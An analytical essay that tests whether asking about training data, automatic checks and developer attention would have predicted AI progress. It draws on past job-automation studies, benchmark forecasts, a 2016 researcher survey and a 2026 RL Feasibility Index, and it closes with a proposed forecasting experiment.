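Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, turns this into a rough formula in which a model's ability at a task depends on the product of four things: how easy the task is to check, how much attention developers give it in training, how much data covers it, and how much it is worth. An AI system wrote that summary of his talk, and he read it through before posting it. In the edited transcript, he makes the same argument without the formula: developers build more training environments where there is more money,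 and many easily checked tasks were probably never included in training.

The four factors are not really separate. Developers give a task attention because it is valuable, and then buy the data and build the checks, so multiplying the factors may count the same advantage several times. Like Wei's law, the formula has no units, and it can't produce a forecast by itself.

In one of Karpathy's examples, models were notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", a question that any computer can check, and developers have since fixed the problem. In April 2026, he said that leading models might still advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, although the point of the trip is to wash the car. What was missing was attention from developers, who can supply it quickly once a failure embarrasses them or loses them money. A forecaster can look for early signs of this attention, such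 as companies recruiting experts in a field to write rubrics or start-ups selling simulated versions of the field's software.

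## Would asking about data and checks have produced better forecasts?

A few people asked about data and checks before language models became good at essays, programming and contest mathematics. Their forecasts are a fairer test of whether asking helps than any explanation written afterwards, but they are few, and most are about jobs rather than benchmarks.

### The 2017 criteria

In *What can machine learning do?* (2017), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave eight criteria for telling which tasks suit machine learning. They credited much of the field's recent progress to the volume of training data available for some tasks, and their criteria include large datasets and clear feedback. They also expected AI to take over more creative work, such as designing a heat exchanger, wherever a computer can check whether a solution is correct, or at least whether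 it is better than another. Jason Wei's verifier's law, published more than seven years later, makes much the same prediction.

The table applies the criteria to three kinds of task. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell didn't rate these tasks, so the ratings are reconstructed with hindsight. The contest problems all have a short final answer, as in MATH.

| Criterion | History essay | Programming | Contest mathematics |
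|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | No | Partly | Yes |
| Large datasets of inputs with matching outputs | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Clear feedback, goals and metrics | No | Yes | Yes |
| No long reasoning that depends on background knowledge or common sense | No | No | No |
| No need to explain the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerance for error | Yes | Partly | No |
| The task changes slowly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
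| No physical dexterity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If "partly" counts as half, programming meets six criteria, contest mathematics five and a half, and essays four and a half. Programming did come early, with Codex writing short programs in 2021. But essays rank last, and ChatGPT was writing passable school essays well before any AI system reached a medal score at the olympiad. Essays score lower because they have no single right output and no clear feedback, but pretraining turned out not to require either one.

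All three tasks fail the criterion about long reasoning. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng's "one-second rule", by which machine learning suits tasks a person can do with about a second of thought. This rule measures how hard a task is for people. A forecaster who used the whole list in 2017 would have asked about data and feedback but could still have expected slow progress in mathematics, because the list also included a rule about human thinking time.

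Brynjolfsson and Mitchell made an exception for Go and chess because a computer can simulate these games quickly and perfectly, and so collect millions of correctly labelled examples. The same reasoning covers proofs written for a proof checker and much of programming, since a computer can run a program as exactly as it can play out a game. But Brynjolfsson and Mitchell didn't extend the exception, and they added that most real-world tasks lack such perfect simulations.

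The data criterion had a different weakness. It required inputs with matching outputs, such as medical records with the correct diagnoses, and few people in 2017 would have counted an ordinary web page. Pretraining turns every page into such pairs, with the text so far as the input and the next token as the output. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, six months after the article. So a forecaster who rightly asked about data in 2017 could still have got the wrong answer, because the answer depended on a training method that was only just emerging. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell did say that their criteria applied to the dominant approach at the time, and that other approaches might suit other tasks.

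### Scores for whole jobs

In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) used a longer version of the criteria to score 964 occupations in O*NET, the US government's database of jobs and the tasks they involve. They recruited people online to rate 2,069 work activities on 23 statements, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation.

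Most jobs have similar scores. The mean is 3.47, the standard deviation is 0.11, and half of all jobs lie between 3.40 and 3.50. Massage therapists have the lowest score, at 2.78, and concierges and mechanical drafters share the highest, at 3.90. Scores for single tasks vary more, from 2.38 to 4.48, but most jobs combine suitable and unsuitable tasks, so the differences average out.

Averaging the statements can also obscure the answers about data and checks. Suppose two of the 23 statements concern these, and a task gets 5 on both and 3 on the other 21. Its average is about 3.17, only 0.17 above that of a task that gets 3 on everything. If data and checks largely determine how fast AI improves at a task, a forecaster would have done better to look only at those two answers.

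*GPTs are GPTs*, a study led by OpenAI researchers, compared these scores with ratings of what language models can do. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Jobs with higher 2018 scores tended to be more exposed when the researchers held eight other measures constant. A 2018 score one standard deviation higher went with about 5 percentage points more exposure when GPT-4 rated the tasks, and about 3.5 points more when people did. The relationship was modest, since exposure had a standard deviation of more than 20 points.

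Steele and Cruz (2026) reached a less favourable result in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. They compared seven measures of how AI might affect jobs and found that the 2018 scores corresponded very little with later measures based on language models. Both results can be true, because Eloundou and colleagues controlled for other factors, such as a job's exposure to robots, while Steele and Cruz compared the measures directly. The two teams' versions of the 2018 scores also differ, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.11. Someone using the scores to rank jobs in 2018 would have relied on the direct relationship, so the weaker result is more relevant to forecasting.

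Neither comparison tests a forecast against what happened. An exposure rating is a judgement about how much time a model could save, and GPT-4 made many of these judgements. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that such ratings assess whether automation is feasible and leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely and how soon it is. Steele and Cruz used records of what people asked Claude and ChatGPT to do, which are closer to actual behaviour. About 85% of the tasks in their data had no recorded Claude queries during a week in August 2025. But usage doesn't measure success either, because people also ask models for help with tasks that the models do badly.

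### Frey and Osborne

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford circulated the best-known forecast about jobs in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2017. As Steele and Cruz describe the method, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 jobs by hand as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict the label from nine O*NET ratings and applied the model to 702 jobs. The ratings cover social skills such as persuasion, creative skills such as originality, and physical demands such as finger dexterity.

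None of the nine ratings concerns data or checks. When Frey and Osborne labelled the 70 jobs, they asked whether computers could do the work if big data was available. Because they assumed plentiful data for every job, differences in data between jobs could play little part in their forecast.

Frey and Osborne gave writers about a 4% chance of automation and mathematicians about 5%. In the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, people put writers' exposure at 82.5%, and GPT-4 put mathematicians' at 100%. Exposure differs from automation, because a model can halve the time a task takes without replacing the person who does it. Still, Frey and Osborne treated originality as a barrier to automation, and writing was one of the first things language models did well. With the other measures held constant, exposure was 3 to 4 points lower for a job that Frey and Osborne thought certain to be automated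 than for one they thought safe.

The 2017 criteria do a little better than this in the same regression. That is weak evidence for asking about data and feedback, because Frey and Osborne were also forecasting robots and older kinds of software.

### Feedback length in Cotra's 2020 forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford the computation to train AI that transforms the economy. Her calculation includes a quantity close to checking, which she called the effective horizon length. It is how long a model has to work before its developers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. In simplified form:

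training computation = computation per second of the model's work × seconds of work per piece of feedback × pieces of feedback needed

If feedback takes ten times as long, training therefore takes ten times as much computation. Cotra's shortest range of feedback times is one second to about 17 minutes, and her longest is about 12 days to 32 years. Training on a task that gives feedback once a day takes 86,400 times as much computation as training on one that gives it every second, or a little over 16 doublings. If the computation available to developers doubles every year, they can train a model on the daily task about 16 years after the other one.

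Unlike the 2017 criteria, Cotra's formula gives dates, but she didn't know how long the feedback for transformative AI would have to be. She therefore spread her probability across the ranges and got a median of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. She made no separate forecasts for essays, programs or contest problems, so we can't tell from her record whether feedback length would have predicted which came first. Feedback can also be quick but unreliable, as when a careless reader grades an essay in a minute.

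### The Hypermind benchmarks again

None of these people forecast benchmark scores, so the following test applies the questions to the Hypermind contest afterwards, with the benefit of hindsight. The last column divides the odds of a right answer in the June 2022 result by the odds in the forecast. On MATH, for example, the forecast of 12.7% means odds of about 0.145, and the result of 50.3% means odds of about 1.01, seven times as high.

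| Benchmark | Automatic check | Related training data | Odds in the result, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer key | 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text (Minerva) | 7.0 times |
| MMLU | Answer key | 1.4 trillion tokens of general text (Chinchilla) | 1.6 times |
| Something Something v2 | Labels | About 169,000 videos | 1.1 times |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Labels, after an automatic attack on each image | 50,000 images | 0.8 times |

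A computer can score all four benchmarks, so asking about checks would not have helped a forecaster predict which result would be surprising. Performance on one of them, adversarial CIFAR-10, fell short of the forecast.

Ranking the benchmarks by amount of data does better. It puts both text benchmarks above both vision benchmarks, and the surprises were larger on the text benchmarks. But a random ranking would do that one time in six, and this one puts MMLU above MATH, although MATH was by far the bigger surprise. The data column also compares tokens with images and videos, which have no common unit.

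More data might not have raised accuracy much on adversarial CIFAR-10 either. In 2021 DeepMind researchers trained a classifier with an extra 100 million computer-generated images and reached only about 66%. Perhaps the generated images were too similar to the original 50,000 to teach the classifier much. If so, a forecaster would have to ask how varied the data is as well as how much of it there is.

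The paper that introduced MATH contained a clue that forecasters could have used at the time. The record of 6.9% belonged to a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained on a special collection of mathematics exercises. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters but no such training, and it scored 5.2%. Nobody had yet reported training a model of GPT-3's size on a large collection of mathematical text, which is how Minerva was later made. A forecaster who asked in August 2021 whether the best systems had used the available text would have noticed that this was an obvious experiment that somebody was likely to run.

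The forecaster couldn't have used the clue to tell how large the gain would be. If they had doubled the forecast odds for any benchmark with abundant text, their MATH forecast would have risen from 12.7% to 22.5%, still 28 points too low. Their MMLU forecast would have risen from 57.1% to 72.7%, going from 10 points too low to 5 points too high. Both forecasts would have improved, but most of the miss on MATH would have remained, and the forecaster had no reason in 2021 to choose doubling over some other adjustment.

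### Eight milestones from the 2016 survey

Katja Grace's 2016 survey provides more cases. It asked machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones, and the table below lists eight, chosen to cover different combinations of data, checks and difficulty rather than at random. The median forecast is the year by which the researchers gave AI an even chance of reaching each milestone. The last three columns are again judgements made with hindsight.

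| Milestone | Median forecast | Reached | Data made by people | Automatic check | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by 2023 | Little | Game score | Low |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | Little | Winnings | High |
| Beat the best players of StarCraft II half the time | 2022 | Disputed, 2019 at the earliest | Many recorded games | Who wins | High |
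| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Not by 2025 | Little | No | Low |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | About 2021 | Very large | Program tests | Medium |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | About 2023 | Very large | Rough score only | Medium |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2022 or 2023 | Very large | No | Medium |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2025 | Large | Proof checker, or a model trained to grade | Very high |

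Several of the dates depend on interpretation. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019, but it didn't play from video of the screen, which the milestone required, and it was never shown to beat the very best players half the time. The Putnam date rests on DeepSeekMath-V2, which beat the top human score on an exam that was already public.

Asking about data would have predicted these results fairly well. Four of the milestones had a large supply of text, and AI reached all of them earlier than the researchers expected. Folding laundry, which has little data, is behind their forecast. Poker also has little human data, but AI reached that milestone about when they expected because a program can learn poker by playing against itself.

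Asking whether answers can be checked would have produced worse forecasts than asking about data. Essays and translation have no exact check, yet AI learned to do both early. The question would also have clearly been wrong about Angry Birds, where it would have predicted early success because the game is scored automatically and a computer can run it as often as a developer likes. AI may have lagged there because few developers tried very hard, as Andrej Karpathy's emphasis on developers' attention would suggest. Another possible reason is that every new level needs fresh physical reasoning, so practice on old levels carries over poorly.

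The strong form of Moravec's paradox, that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, also fits the table. A forecaster using it would have expected surprises on poker and the Putnam and disappointment on laundry and Angry Birds. On those four milestones, it is about as accurate as the data question. Essays, translation and simple programs are of medium difficulty for people, so the paradox gives no clear prediction for them, while the data question does. That advantage covers only three milestones, too few to choose between the rules.

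The Putnam is the strongest case against judging a task by how hard it is for people. The researchers expected AI to match the best entrants about 24 years after it could write a school essay, but the actual gap was two or three years. The survey didn't ask for their reasons, so they may have had machine-related ones for such a late date. Part of the error also comes from how far ahead they were looking, since a milestone expected in eight years can't arrive 25 years early. Simple Python code was expected in eight years and took about five, while the Putnam milestone was expected in 34 and took about nine.

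### From a checklist to a forecast

Anyone who fills in such a table today already knows how the forecasts turned out, and small choices change the result. For example, Angry Birds has "little" data if only human play counts, but an unlimited amount if a program's own practice counts. If somebody had rated all 32 milestones in 2016, those ratings would be much stronger evidence.

Forecasters also can't tell from these questions when progress will come. Go had a perfect check for decades before a program beat a champion. In 2022 a reader who worked with robots replied to a public bet about AI benchmarks with forecasts of their own. They expected more progress in programming than in mathematics because a lot of code was available, but predicted that even in 2030 no model would solve 80% of the hardest problems in a well-known collection of programming exercises. Developers seldom report scores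 on that collection now, but in September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the leading university programming contest, which suggests that the forecast was much too cautious.

The same reader expected that by 2030 no model would pass 90% on MATH or win gold at the olympiad, but models have already done both. They also doubted that models would reach 80% in every MMLU subject, mainly because some subjects lacked structured data and gave developers little incentive. GPT-4's average passed 80% within a year, though an average is easier to raise than the worst subject. The reader had considered both data and incentives and still expected far too little progress.

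Reasoning about checks can also make forecasts too high. In the survey for 2025, some respondents argued that reasoning models were especially suited to coding tasks, and they overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score.

Computing power makes the benchmark comparison hard to interpret. Training Minerva took vastly more computation than training classifiers for CIFAR-10, so the benchmarks with the most data were also those where models used the most computation. The effects of data and computation can be partly separated, because Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same computation and more text. But developers trained large language models partly because enough text existed to make the computation worthwhile. A forecaster who predicted only the growth in spending would have needed to know where companies would spend the money, and the supply of text was a reasonable guide.

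A recent trend already reflects whatever data and checks developers are using, so asking about them may add nothing while the trend continues. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a formula that extended current trends beat individual forecasters. The questions are more useful when a trend is about to break. In 2021, the trend on MATH came from models that were either large or trained on plenty of mathematical text, but not both. In 2024, until OpenAI released o1, scores on contest mathematics came mostly from models that had never been trained at length on problems with checkable answers. In each case, a forecaster needed to know whether developers had already used the data or the check, not only whether it existed.

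This version of the question is harder to answer because companies stopped publishing most details of their training. An outsider in 2026 often can't tell which data and checks a model has already used. Before o1, an outsider could still have noticed that few published models had been trained this way, but would have had to guess when a company would make it work.

### The RL Feasibility Index

The most detailed checklist so far is the RL (reinforcement learning) Feasibility Index, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink introduced in 2026. It uses an AI model to rate how feasible it would be to build a training environment for each of 17,951 tasks in O*NET. Tasks that need a physical body, about 44% of the total, get zero. The model rates every other task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

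| Dimension | A high rating means |
|---|---|
| Verification | A program can decide whether the result is right |
| Simulability | A computer can reproduce the setting cheaply |
| Observability | The relevant information is available in digital form |
| Variability | One instance of the task is much like another |
| Decision depth | The task needs few decisions in sequence |
| Feedback | Signals about performance come often and concern specific steps |
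| Tool access | Software can do the task without clicking through screens |
| Tangibility | The task leaves a finished product that someone can grade |

The index linearly rescales the average rating from a 1–10 scale to a 0–100 scale. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical jobs have the highest average, at 56, and construction has the lowest, at 8.

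None of the eight dimensions in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index measures how much training text exists. They assume that developers start from a capable pretrained model, so the index concerns checking and practice. It would not have predicted AI's early success at writing essays. It gives low scores to some jobs that Eloundou and colleagues rate as highly exposed, including writers and editors.

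The equal weights are open to the same objection as the 2018 average. The paper calls a simulated setting a prerequisite, without which reinforcement learning is impractical. Yet a task rated 10 for verification, 1 for simulability and 5 for everything else averages 5.125, for an index of about 46. That is not far below the mean of 52 for tasks that don't need a body. Multiplying the ratings instead of averaging them would penalise a missing prerequisite much more heavily.

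A single factor also accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight ratings, so they may largely reflect the AI rater's overall judgment of how trainable a task is. Only tool access clearly varies separately from the others. A forecaster would therefore have trouble using these ratings to tell whether verification matters more than, say, frequent feedback.

Across all tasks, the index correlates strongly with the main exposure measure from *GPTs are GPTs* (0.912 across jobs). Much of this agreement comes from manual work, which scores low on both measures. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out the physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.379. With the human-rated version of the exposure measure, it was −0.102, or practically no relationship.

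Low agreement shows that the index measures something different, which would be a strength if the index predicted progress better, but nobody knows yet whether it does. Three AI models from different companies gave very similar job scores, with correlations of at least 0.965, but raters can agree and still be wrong. Models trained in recent years were also trained on a lot of text about how good AI is at programming, so their ratings may contain hindsight too. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe checking the index against actual automation as a natural next step.

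### A test that could settle the question

The index has one advantage over every table above, because its ratings were published before the results could be known. The rater is instructed to consider methods that exist now or could plausibly exist within five years, so the ratings imply a rough prediction for 2031. The most informative ratings are those that differ from exposure ratings. The index gives high scores to air traffic controllers and power plant operators, who work with instruments and get quick feedback but handle little text, and low scores to writers, editors and physicists. If checks matter more than text, AI should improve faster at the digital parts of the controllers' and operators' jobs than at the work of writers, editors and physicists.

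A better test would measure performance directly and include the amount of training data as a factor. Researchers could draw about 200 digital tasks at random from O*NET, so that the sample doesn't favour tasks that are easy to score. Separate groups of raters would judge how much related material exists, how easily and reliably a computer could check the result, how long a skilled person takes, and how many people can do the task. Another group would rate how much money AI companies could expect to make from each task. The researchers would fix these ratings before testing any model and keep the exact tasks private so that no developer could train on them.

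Professionals in each field would then grade the work of the best available models every six months, without knowing which model produced it. With 200 tasks, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.2 between a rating and the rate of improvement. A test of this size could also show whether the ratings predict how fast AI improves or only where it is strong at the start. In computer use, for example, models began far behind but then improved about as fast as they did in software.

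To test the advice to forecasters, the researchers would also give every forecaster the first year of scores and randomly assign each one to one of three groups. The first group would see only the scores, the second would also see the ratings for data and checks, and the third would see the scores and the ratings for difficulty. All three groups would forecast the second year's results and earn prizes under a proper scoring rule. If the forecasters who saw the data and check ratings did no better than those who saw only the scores, asking about data and checks would have little practical value for forecasting a year ahead, even if data and checks do cause the progress.
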